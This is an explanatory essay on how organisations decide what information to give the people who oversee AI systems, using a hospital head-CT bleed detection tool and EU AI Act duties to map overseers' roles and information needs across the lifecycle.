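# Deciding what to tell the people who oversee an AI system: transparency, performance and roles across the lifecycle

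## What human oversight, transparency, performance and role comprehension mean

Human oversight of an AI system means that an organisation assigns people, called overseers, to monitor the system and intervene when needed, in order to reduce the risks of its use. Hospitals, employers and public authorities use it where a wrong output could injure someone or cause them to lose a job or a benefit, and the European Union's AI Act requires oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Overseers can act only on what they know, so somebody has to decide what to tell them.

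*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through a radiology case in which an AI tool analyses head CT scans for acute bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions, gives a probability of haemorrhage and can move a worrying scan up the worklist. A radiologist checks each flag against the images and the patient's history, and may override it. A senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a decline in the tool's accuracy over time as scanners, patients or software change. A missed bleed can delay a referral to neurosurgery. A false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment, and a long run of false alarms makes staff less attentive to correct flags.

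Each of these people needs different information from the hospital. The radiologist works under time pressure and wants to know how far to trust this flag on this scan. The safety officer needs three months of logged flags, which would be useless to the radiologist while she is reading a scan. The senior radiologist needs the single case, together with what the tool displayed and what the radiologist then decided.

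### Oversight, and when it is effective

Gaube and colleagues' framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for action. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

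Under this definition, oversight must be "deliberate". A nurse who happens to notice an odd flag is not an overseer, because nobody has given her that duty, trained her for it or told her whom to call. Not everyone who operates an AI system is an overseer either. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on the same seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, gives the example of patients who use a mental health chatbot. Several people and organisations can share the duty at different levels, from checking single outputs to monitoring long-term patterns and legal compliance. The safety officer therefore counts as an overseer, although she may never review an individual scan. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection authority, focuses more narrowly on real-time supervision. It treats this as potentially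 the most consequential kind of oversight, since a person can still stop an output before it takes effect.

The radiologist is a harder case. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person a gate, a working part of the process, if the process would not produce a decision without them, and a switch if it would but they can step in to change the result. On their account, only a switch can be an overseer. A radiologist who must sign every report is a gate for the report but a switch for the tool's reordering of the worklist, which goes ahead without her. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both positions, and so do Gaube and colleagues, whose framework describes roles rather than individuals. When she holds both, reading the scans herself keeps her engaged and familiar with the work, but it may take away some of the distance that a critical check requires.

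What must be true of a person for their oversight to work? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if all four are met:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives none, and neither does an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
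- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risks, with due regard to the other interests at stake. A hiring manager whose job is to pick the strongest candidates may be a poor guard against unfair selection if the only remedy is to interview people who look weaker on paper.

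Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. They leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different amounts.

These conditions describe the overseer, whereas the Dagstuhl definition concerns the harm that oversight prevents. Both are useful. A hospital can check before launch whether its radiologists have the time and authority to override a flag, but it can count the injuries avoided only once it has enough cases.

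Information mainly affects epistemic access, which is one of the four conditions, and it cannot make up for missing authority. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. More information would therefore not have made the group an effective overseer.

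### Kinds of transparency

Transparency means making information about a system's workings, limits, state or outputs available to a particular person. It depends on the person because a radiologist may not understand a file that satisfies a regulator. The word also has a second, nearly opposite sense. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart distinguish seeing into a technology, to understand and control it, from seeing through it to the task, as a practised driver attends to the road and forgets the steering wheel. Calls for transparent AI almost always concern the first sense. But the two compete for attention, because a radiologist who is working out how the tool arrived at its flag has less attention for the scan.

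An explanation is information on why the system produced a particular output. *AI Governance Roundtable #2* (Chen, 2024), a report on a meeting of officials, companies and academics in Singapore, treats explanation and transparency as separate, but notes that others count explanation as part of transparency. The broader definition of transparency suits oversight better, because an overseer's screen shows explanations alongside several other kinds of information, each of which answers a different question.

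| Kind | What it contains | In the head-CT case |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Purpose, training data, known limits | A warning that the tool does worse on scans blurred by movement |
| Performance figures | Accuracy and error rates over many cases | The share of bleeds that the tool missed last quarter |
| Confidence values | An estimate of how likely one output is to be right | A haemorrhage probability of 80% |
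| Explanations | Why the system produced one output | A heatmap over the regions that most influenced the flag |
| Logs | A record of outputs and of people's responses | Each flag, with the radiologist's decision to accept or override it |
| Visible reasoning | Text that a language model generates on the way to its answer | None from an image classifier; possibly some from a model that drafts the report |

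This information arises at different points in the system's lifecycle, from design and training through testing, release and operation to change and retirement. It also starts out with different organisations. Under the AI Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The company behind the CT tool, as provider, knows what data went into training. The hospital, as deployer, knows which scanners it owns and how often its radiologists disagree with the flags.

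Any of these kinds can also be wrong. Gaube and colleagues list poorly calibrated confidence scores and misleading heatmaps among the ways the radiologist's aids can fail. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. If the tool gives each of a hundred scans an 80% chance of containing a bleed and only 60 do, the radiologist may trust it too much. Logs can have gaps, and documentation goes out of date when the provider changes the model. Visible reasoning may omit whatever actually determined the answer. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from a system's visible reasoning and actions what it is doing and why.

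### Three things that "performance" can mean

People who argue over whether transparency reduces performance often mean different things by "performance". System performance is how accurately and quickly the AI system does its task alone. The overseer's own success is the share of the system's errors they catch. Joint performance, which the patient depends on, is how accurately and quickly the system and its human users or overseers do the task together.

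A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. Suppose 100 scans contain a bleed and the tool alone flags 90 of them. The radiologist finds 6 of the 10 it missed, a catch rate of 60%, but also dismisses 4 correct flags, so together they find 92. If she would have found 94 without the tool, the pair finds more bleeds than the tool alone but fewer than she would have alone.

Now let the hospital switch to a simpler tool that flags only 87 of the bleeds but whose weak spots the radiologist knows well. If she finds 9 of its 13 misses and dismisses 2 correct flags, the pair finds 94. System performance has dropped by three scans and joint performance has risen by two. Had she found only 5 of the misses, the pair would have ended at 90 and the switch would have been a mistake. The tool's solo accuracy, which is the number a provider is most likely to advertise, cannot settle which of these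 will happen. (A full account would treat false alarms and reading time in the same way.)

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for an overseer to be effective. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder because the person must notice that a confident-looking output is wrong. Synergy requires people to override bad outputs and leave good ones alone, well enough that the person and system together outperform either one working alone. It would be rash to assume synergy. The EDPS lists the belief that humans and machines work better together as one of the flawed assumptions behind oversight, and Sterz and colleagues call the research results on human oversight mixed.

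One reason is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI output that the person could have rejected. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists. The four dismissed flags in the example above are cases of the opposite failure, overriding a system that was right.

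### Role comprehension

An actor has role comprehension when they correctly understand what they, the other people and the AI system are each expected to do, allowed to do and accountable for. The radiologist in the CT case needs to know that she may overrule the tool without asking anyone. She also needs to know that the tool looks only for certain acute findings, so an unflagged scan could still show other problems, and that the senior radiologist's audit may come too late to help the patient being scanned.

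Role comprehension is not a standard term. Organisational psychologists mostly write about role clarity and its opposite, role ambiguity, which describe whether a worker has a definite or vague idea of what the job requires. Researchers on cockpit automation write about mode awareness, a pilot's grasp of which mode the automation is in and therefore what it will do next. Langer and colleagues write about the clarity of oversight roles and duties. None of these terms quite covers correct knowledge of everyone's role, including the machine's. A radiologist may feel clear about her role and still be mistaken, for instance if she believes that someone else re-reads every scan she passes.

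In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked twelve people with grading experience to oversee an AI system that marked student tests. Most began in their old role, grading every test themselves and comparing the marks, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One participant had known that the job was oversight but "reverted to old habits of grading exams", and blamed the format of the answers. Another suspected that more information about the system would have made it easier to shift from grading to oversight. That is one participant's guess in a very small study, but it is difficult to know one's own part in a division of labour without knowing what the other party can do.

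The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the same connection. Boeing fitted the aircraft with an automated function, MCAS, that adjusted the stabiliser and could push the nose down. According to the EDPS, Boeing assumed that MCAS would handle the structured task and pilots would handle unusual situations. Pilots had little information about MCAS and inadequate training on it, and in the emergencies they hesitated or struggled to override it. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing everyone on board. The EDPS names misaligned roles among the contributing causes.

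### How the three pull against each other

One reason not to tell every overseer everything is that reading even helpful information adds to their workload, the mental effort and time that a task demands. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise AI agents, warns designers of trade-offs between understanding the system, workload and human cognition. In some experiments, added information has made people's decisions worse. Chen mentions other drawbacks of disclosure, such as the administrative burden, the exposure of trade secrets and the risk that attackers reconstruct training data from what a company reveals.

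An organisation that insists on a system whose outputs people can follow may also have to accept a less accurate one. Chen presents it as well documented that decision trees and regression models are easier to explain but often less accurate than opaque models. A strict demand for explainability in high-risk uses could therefore rule out the most accurate models where errors do the most harm.

Dividing the work reduces how much each person needs to know about the system. The safety officer can follow drift statistics while the radiologist reads scans. But each also has to know who is watching what and whom to tell about a concern. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, writing down the roles exposed a risk that each would leave responsibility to the other.

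Researchers disagree about whether these trade-offs are unavoidable. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that a system can combine high human control with high automation, a position that *Interpretable Context Methodology* (2026) summarises with approval. His claim does not directly contradict Chen's, since a system might be easy to stop and correct while its inner workings stay obscure. Sterz and colleagues describe a more direct counterexample, in which a system proposes a set of answers built to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The system decides alone if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On certain tasks, accuracy was higher when people could choose only from that set. The set conveys the system's uncertainty and also leaves the person fewer options to weigh, so in this design at least, being open about uncertainty did not require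 giving up accuracy.

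## Who oversees an AI system at each stage of its life

A hospital must know who oversees its AI system before it can decide what to tell them. The radiologist using the tool is easy to identify, but it is harder to identify everyone who affects what she can do, such as the engineer who decided months earlier whether flags would come with an override button, or the analyst who should notice if the tool gets worse.

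In a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg sorts human involvement by when it happens. Developers make technical decisions at design time, people monitor and intervene at run time, and others examine outputs later, at inspection time. She points out that the EU AI Act applies the term "human oversight" to only a small part of this involvement. Under the Act, an overseer watches the system during its use and must be able to intervene, for example by stopping it or overriding its output. The engineer is therefore not an overseer in the legal sense, but she still belongs on the hospital's list because the radiologist's power to override depends on her work.

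### Drawing up the list

Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting who does what. It starts with the task and its risks, then covers the AI system, its known failure modes, the people who work with it and the rules they work under. For each group of overseers, it lists abilities, authority, responsibilities and intentions. When Gaube and colleagues tried the template out, they found that detailed answers required expertise in the work itself, the technology, and AI governance and ethics, so an IT department that fills it in alone will probably leave gaps.

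The template is organized by layers of oversight rather than stages of the lifecycle. To cover the lifecycle, a hospital can ask four questions at every stage from design to retirement: who acts, what must they watch, what may they change, and whom do they tell about a problem they don't have the power to fix? The last question helps show where nobody has been named. If the safety officer's answer is "the vendor", a specific person at the vendor has to receive her report and be able to act on it.

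For the head-CT tool, the answers might look like this. The three rows on operation follow the roles Gaube and colleagues worked out, and the other rows are illustrative.

| Stage | Who acts | What they watch | What they may change | Whom they tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Provider's engineers, with radiologists as advisers | Whether a radiologist could notice and correct a wrong flag | Intended use, interface, override and stop functions | Provider's management |
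| Training | Provider's data scientists | Scanner types or patient groups with too few scans | Training data and model | Provider's safety engineers |
| Testing | Provider's test team and any outside assessor | Missed bleeds and false alarms, by scanner and patient group | Whether the tool is ready for release | Provider's management |
| Release | Hospital's clinical lead and IT staff, provider's support staff | Whether the tool works on the hospital's own scanners | Settings, local protocol, which scans go to the tool | Hospital's AI committee, provider |
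| Operation: single scans | Radiologist on duty | Flags, heatmaps and scores, against the images and the patient's history | The report and the reading order | Senior radiologist, IT staff |
| Operation: patterns | Senior radiologists, clinical safety officer, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, processing times | Scope of use, protocols, staff training; may suspend the tool | AI committee, provider |
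| Operation: rules | Compliance officers, regulators | Audit findings, adverse events, uses outside the tool's approval | May order retraining, restrict use or withdraw certification | Hospital management, national authority |
| Change | Provider's engineers, clinical safety officer | Shifts in results after an update or a new scanning protocol | Whether to accept, delay or reverse the change | AI committee, compliance officer |
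| Retirement | Clinical lead, IT staff | Staff or software that still depend on the flags | Switch-off date, fallback procedure, storage of logs | Hospital management, provider |

A list of overseers drawn up during office hours can omit the people who work at night. Radiology departments sometimes outsource out-of-hours reading to other companies, and Gaube and colleagues note that these companies may use different AI systems. If they do, the night reader oversees a tool that may not appear in the safety officer's statistics.

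The provider may update the model, or the hospital may change its scanning protocol, which gives an unchanged model unfamiliar images. Someone has to tell the safety officer about either change. Gaube and colleagues describe a stricter routine in air traffic control, where a changed system often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use it.

Retirement needs its own row because people may have come to depend on the tool. Gaube and colleagues warn that working with AI can weaken the expertise people need to oversee it, partly through lack of practice. Radiologists who have let the tool sort their worklist for years may be slower at sorting it themselves. Many air traffic organisations keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to let every aircraft land safely. A radiology department could at least keep a written rule for ordering urgent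 scans by hand.

### Three layers and one loop

Operation has three rows because Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a person checks individual outputs as they occur and can halt, change or override them before they do harm. In systemic oversight, people follow many cases over days or weeks and change the system, or the work around it, to prevent future harm. In compliance oversight, people enforce legal and contractual duties.

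Some layers of oversight check the system more often than others. In the CT case, the radiologist monitors continuously, senior staff hold weekly or monthly reviews, and regulators rely on periodic audits. An incident can trigger a review or an audit sooner. (Gaube and colleagues' general definition includes real-time monitoring by compliance officers, which does not fit their own example.) The interval matters because a problem too subtle to notice in any single case can last until the next review. In another of Gaube and colleagues' cases, people with type 1 diabetes check their automated insulin pump several times an hour, but their clinicians review the accumulated data only once a quarter unless someone reports a safety incident.

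Overseers in every layer follow the same loop. They monitor the system, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, decide what to do, and either intervene or leave things as they are. Then they monitor again, because an intervention changes the situation.

Suppose the CT tool starts to mistake harmless calcifications for bleeds after a scanner update. The radiologist compares a flag with the image and sees a calcification. She considers what would happen if someone acted on the flag, overrides it and files a discrepancy report. This takes a few minutes and protects the patient, but she cannot know whether the error is a one-off or the start of a trend.

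At the next weekly review, the safety officer finds a cluster of overrides, all from one scanner. She assesses how widespread the fault is, how long it has lasted and how much it matters clinically. She takes her assessment to the hospital's radiology governance committee, which limits the tool to other scanners. The clinical lead suspends it on the affected one, informs the digital health team and reports the fault to the vendor. Meanwhile, a compliance officer checks whether the hospital is still using the tool within its approval and may require the vendor to retrain it. Someone must also tell the radiologists about the suspension. Otherwise, they may take the absence of flags from that scanner as reassurance.

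This chain depends on the radiologist filing her report. Gaube and colleagues' CT case includes predefined rules for escalating critical medical findings, but radiologists accept or reject the tool's outputs at their own discretion and document significant discrepancies "where required". A busy radiologist could override twenty bad flags in a week and report none. Gaube and colleagues list delayed escalation and uncertainty about when to intervene among the risks of real-time oversight. At the systemic layer, they warn that aggregate figures can hide clinically important errors and that staff can get so used to a fault that they stop treating it as one. A hospital could rely less on voluntary reports by logging every override automatically and starting a review when overrides reach a set number.

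Gaube and colleagues say that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which several AI models or agents interact, and that such systems may require guardrails before deployment. More of the responsibility then falls on the people listed in the design and testing rows.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The AI Act divides duties between organisations and leaves each organisation to choose the people who carry them out. For high-risk systems, Article 14 covers what the provider must build, and Article 26 covers what the deployer must do with it. Article 25 sets out when a deployer takes on the provider's duties.

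**Article 14** requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must be proportionate to those risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a warning display or a limit on what the system may do. In the instructions for use, it can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

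Article 14 also lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely. With the CT tool, a radiologist should be able to find out that movement blurs the scans and makes the flags less reliable, and should be able to dismiss a flag easily. According to Lauber-Rönsberg, the Act specifies little else about technical design, so the provider has to determine which measures are good enough.

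**Article 26** requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Lauber-Rönsberg notes that these people may be employees who use the system in their own work or third parties, so an outsourced night reader would qualify. The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national authority. The law therefore requires part of what is in the last column of the hospital's table.

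The two duties depend on each other. Even a well-trained radiologist will seldom use an override under time pressure if the provider has put it three menus deep. A well-designed override is also of little use if the hospital discourages staff from disagreeing with the tool.

Under Article 25, another organisation can become the provider of a high-risk system in three ways: by putting its own name or trademark on the system, by modifying it substantially, or by changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The change of purpose is the easiest to make by accident. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a post on a legal blog, gives the example of an organisation that builds an agent to screen CVs. A hospital that buys its CT tool and uses it as supplied remains a deployer. If its personnel department sets up a general-purpose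 chatbot to rank job applicants, the hospital may become a provider and have to assess risks, write technical documentation and declare that the system conforms to the law. It would then also have to fill in the design, training and testing rows, even though someone else trained the model.

The 2026 amendments give such an organisation some help. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* (2026) reports that Article 25 now sets out how the original provider must cooperate, including by supplying necessary information and targeted technical access. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

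### What changed in 2026, and when the duties apply

Mondaq lists no change to Article 14 or Article 26 among the key amendments, though anyone with legal duties should check the consolidated text. A related duty did become weaker. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, instead requires them to take measures to support the development of that literacy. Article 26 separately requires overseers to be competent and trained, so a hospital cannot rely on the weaker literacy rule when it picks the person who checks the flags.

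According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product law, such as medical devices. The hiring system must therefore comply eight months before the CT tool. These dates are fixed, regardless of when the technical standards are ready. Delays to those standards were one reason the duties were postponed.

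Some systems may be exempt for longer. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A private hospital could therefore buy a CT tool in 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying. For products such as medical devices, the Commission may also limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. A missed bleed is just as harmful under either exception, so a hospital has reason to draw up its list of overseers whatever the date.

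The Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 to help organisations work out whether a system is high-risk, and consulted on them until 23 June. The guidelines are not binding, but according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), national authorities are likely to use them as a benchmark, and a final version is likely before the duties apply.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a system can be high-risk under the draft even if a person makes the final decision, because human involvement does not change the purpose the provider intends for the system. The draft also treats several connected AI systems as one if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so an organisation cannot avoid the duties by splitting a hiring system into a transcriber, a scorer and a ranker.

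### Two other ways to divide the work

The AI Act requires a hospital to appoint overseers, but it does not specify who inside the hospital is responsible for each risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to doing so for providers of general-purpose models, who can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Its Commitment 8 concerns responsibility for systemic risks, the large-scale risks that the most capable models pose.

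The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a provider must define and allocate. Under the code, risk oversight means supervising how the provider assesses and reduces risk. Risk ownership means managing the risks, including the response to serious incidents. Risk support and monitoring means helping the risk owners and tracking their work. Risk assurance means checking independently whether all of this is adequate and reporting to the board or a similar body. The provider must give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. The Commission finds that the allocation of responsibilities is the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification.

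A hospital could borrow this scheme for its CT tool. The board would oversee, the clinical lead would own the risk of missed bleeds, the safety officer would support and monitor, and an internal auditor would provide assurance. The scheme is useful because it separates the person who manages a risk from the person who vouches that it is managed well. But Commitment 8 concerns only the company that provides the model and assigns no role to a radiologist who sees the tool's flag on her screen.

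The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes "AI actors" by the tasks they perform across the lifecycle: design, development, deployment, operation and monitoring, and testing and evaluation. It also includes human factors, domain expertise, impact assessment, procurement, and governance and oversight. One person may perform several tasks, but NIST recommends that the people who build a model not verify it.

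NIST's list is better than the Act's two roles, provider and deployer, at revealing work that nobody is doing. For example, a hospital that goes through the list will notice that whoever negotiates the purchase decides whether the vendor has to hand over error rates. The list is weaker on accountability, because a task can have five participants without any of them owning it. A hospital can combine the schemes by using NIST's tasks to look for gaps, giving each risk one owner as in Commitment 8, and then checking the result against the Act.

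### The people who connect the system

After a company develops a model, an integrator often makes it work in the particular place where people will use it. The integrator may be a contractor, a software company or the deployer's own IT department. In the CT case, the integrator links the tool to the scanners, the image archive, the patient records and the reporting software. Accounts of responsibility tend to go straight from developer to user, but the argument for listing integrators separately is that they control what information passes between the model and its overseers.

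In their CT example, Gaube and colleagues list images that never reach the AI server as one of the technical failures. The overseers they name are radiologists, senior clinicians, safety and quality teams, system designers, compliance officers and regulators. IT staff appear only as people others coordinate with. But if images stop arriving and the display does not report the fault, the radiologist sees a scan without a flag and cannot tell whether the tool found nothing or never received the images. The provider may not know that anything is wrong, and the person most likely to notice is whoever maintains the connection.

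Other schemes do include integrators, and a single template is weak evidence that they are often left out. NIST mentions system integrators among the people who carry out deployment tasks. In the air traffic control case, Gaube and colleagues place system and safety engineers between operations and development. These engineers find the causes of problems that controllers report and translate them into technical specifications. The AI Act has no separate category for integrators, but under Article 25 an integrator can become the provider of a high-risk system by rebranding it, modifying it substantially or giving a general-purpose model a high-risk purpose.

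If a vendor installs and maintains its own tool, the same people act as vendor and integrator, so a separate entry for the integrator would only add a handover. Otherwise, the hospital should name the integrator in the release, operation and change rows, with a duty to report any break in the connection.

### Whether naming the actors helps

Naming an owner for each risk makes it less likely to go unwatched, and dividing duties reduces what each person has to learn. In a hiring example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI system transcribes applicants' recorded video interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, which can lower their scores. A hiring manager checks the sound and transcription errors for individual applicants, a technician monitors fairness measures across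 groups, and compliance officers judge whether a reported problem actually concerns fairness. This division spares the technician from learning to assess applicants and the manager from learning to interpret a fairness dashboard.

The same division created the diffusion of responsibility mentioned earlier, in which each of two designated overseers could leave the task to the other. Gaube and colleagues' completed template suggests how this might happen. It lists overseers in three roles, all of whom use their own discretion about when to intervene. The technician and the compliance officers may stop the scoring, but neither has to. A technician who sees scores fall for one group could send a warning and wait for a ruling on fairness, while the compliance officer assumes the technician would have stopped the system for anything urgent.

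Beyond hiring, Gaube and colleagues also list diffusion of responsibility as a risk of systemic oversight in the CT case, and unclear responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors as a risk in air traffic control. Only the insulin case lacks a similar entry, perhaps because the patient is usually the only person watching the pump from hour to hour.

As a remedy, Gaube and colleagues call for clearer role definitions and accountability mechanisms, but don't go into detail. In the hiring case, a rule could require the technician to stop the scoring when a fairness measure crosses a set limit, and allow only a compliance officer to restart it. For less urgent problems, the person who reports a concern could remain responsible for it until a colleague confirms in writing that they have taken it over. Rules like these prevent situations where two people are allowed to act but neither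 is required to. However, they take time to follow, and a limit that is too sensitive would stop the system unnecessarily.

Two overseers with overlapping powers could wait for each other whether or not anyone had written their names down, so naming them did not cause the gap. Gaube and colleagues found the problem because they wrote the roles out. This supports making the list, but only to a limited extent, because they applied their own template to four cases on paper and did not measure whether organisations that use it detect more errors or prevent more harm.

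Naming someone as responsible can also do harm if that person has no power to act. Gaube and colleagues cite the researcher M. C. Elish on how blame for a failure can shift from the designers or the organisation to an individual overseer, who becomes a scapegoat. A hospital that makes the radiologist answerable for every wrong flag, but gives her forty seconds per scan and no way to have the tool suspended, has made blame easier to assign without making patients safer. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring that overseers have authority and support as well as competence. If the hospital's table lists nothing that a person with a duty to watch may change, that person can report problems but cannot own the risk.

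## What each actor needs to know

The hospital's table of actors has a column for what each person may change. That column is a good place to start when deciding what to tell them, because a fact helps overseers only if it could change what they do. If the hospital instead asks people what they would like to know, nothing limits the length of the list.

### Deriving information needs from duties

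The hospital can work through each actor's duties in four steps:

1. List the decisions the actor must take, with the alternatives. "Monitor the tool" is too vague. "Keep the tool running on scanner 3 or suspend it there" is a decision.
2. For each decision, write down the evidence that would change it.
3. Note how soon the actor needs that evidence, meaning the last moment at which she could still act on it.
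4. Choose a form that she can use with the training and time she has.

The second step keeps the list short. Suppose the radiologist has looked at a scan once and puts the chance of a bleed at 10%. The tool has not flagged the scan, and she will take a slower second look only if the chance of a bleed is still above 2%. On sharp scans, the tool flags 90% of bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of scans without one. Out of 1,000 such scans, 100 contain a bleed and the tool misses 10 of them, while 810 of the 900 clean scans also go unflagged. An unflagged scan therefore has a 10 in 820 chance of containing a bleed, about 1.2%, and she moves on. (All these figures are invented.)

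Now suppose the patient moved, and the tool finds only 60% of bleeds on blurred scans. It misses 40 of the 100, so the chance of a bleed in an unflagged scan is 40 in 850, or 4.7%, and she should look again. She needs to know about the drop on blurred scans because it changes what she does. The tool's average accuracy over all scans would have misled her, and the number of layers in its neural network would have made no difference. This calculation assumes that the tool's misses are unrelated to hers. If blur makes bleeds harder for both her and the tool to detect, a missing flag is even less reassuring.

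Gaube and colleagues name three conditions for successful monitoring, and the finished list can be checked against them. The information must be available in time, the overseer must be able to detect it, and she must interpret it correctly. The blur warning fails the first condition if it is in a manual that only the purchasing department has opened. It fails the second if it looks the same as ten routine notices. It fails the third if she takes "reduced sensitivity" to mean more false alarms, when it means more missed bleeds.

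For four actors in the CT case, the lists might look like this:

| Actor | Decisions | Evidence that would change them | How soon | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Accept or override a flag; look again at an unflagged scan | The suspect region, a calibrated probability, a warning that the tool handles this kind of scan badly or never received it | Before she signs the report | Brief, and next to the scan |
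| Clinical safety officer | Keep, limit or suspend the tool on a scanner | Overrides, confirmed misses and alert rates for each scanner, with the number of scans; notice of updates | Weekly, or the same day after serious harm | Rates over time, with links to single cases |
| Developer | Retrain the model, change the threshold for a flag, warn other hospitals | Images the tool got wrong, the confirmed diagnosis, scanner settings, software version | Days for a warning, weeks for retraining | Files that software can process, without patients' names |
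| Regulator | Allow the tool on the market, order a correction, restrict or withdraw it | Test results set against the provider's claims, serious incidents across hospitals, history of changes | Before sale, at audits, and soon after an incident | Documents for a specific software version, and the means to repeat the tests |

Two actors who need to know about the same event still need different facts about it. Suppose radiologists overrode eight flags from scanner 3 last week. The safety officer can learn little from that number until she knows how many flags there were. If radiologists usually override 5% of flags, she would expect about 20 overrides from 400 flags, so eight is low. She would expect only two from 40 flags, and eight or more would occur by chance in fewer than one such week in a thousand.

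The developer needs the eight images and the diagnoses that doctors later confirmed, since an override only shows that a radiologist disagreed with the tool. Confirmation may take days or weeks. Until then, the safety officer has to rely on overrides, which are weaker evidence than confirmed misses. The regulator wants to know whether other hospitals have had the same problem, which no single hospital can tell her.

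The procedure identifies evidence only for decisions that someone has foreseen. A radiologist who notices something odd that fits no category needs a way to report it, so the hospital should provide a free-text field and assign someone to read the reports. The lists also go out of date. A radiologist in her first week with the tool may want examples of its typical mistakes, but a year later she will already know them.

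### Schemes that sort information by audience

Several researchers and standards bodies have already sorted audiences into groups, which could save a hospital some of this work. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles around a machine learning system. Creators own or build the system. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions informed by those outputs. Decision-subjects are affected by those decisions, data-subjects are the people whose personal data was used in training, and examiners audit or investigate the system. The CT radiologist is both an operator and an executor.

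Tomsett and colleagues then ask what kind of information each role needs. Executors mostly need explanations of outputs. Operators need these too, and may need to understand the system's internals if that helps them ask it better questions. Data-subjects never see an output, so only information about the system and its training data can help them. Creators and examiners need both kinds. An examiner who investigates a past decision also needs the explanation the system gave at the time, so the system must either store its explanations or be able to regenerate them exactly. Regenerating them could take a lot of resources if the model keeps learning.

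The roles can be hard to assign. In a scenario about medical advice, Tomsett and colleagues disagreed about who the executor was. The doctor acts on the system's advice and is responsible for the treatment, but the patient makes the final decision about whether to have it. If the patient is an executor, she needs an explanation while she can still refuse treatment.

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object that such schemes confuse what people know with what they need. An auditor may want the same detailed view of a model's features as a developer but lack a developer's training. Doctors and patients may both count as "consumers" of a model but need very different explanations. Ranking people from novice to expert does not solve this, because it leaves out what they have learned from practice or from their own lives.

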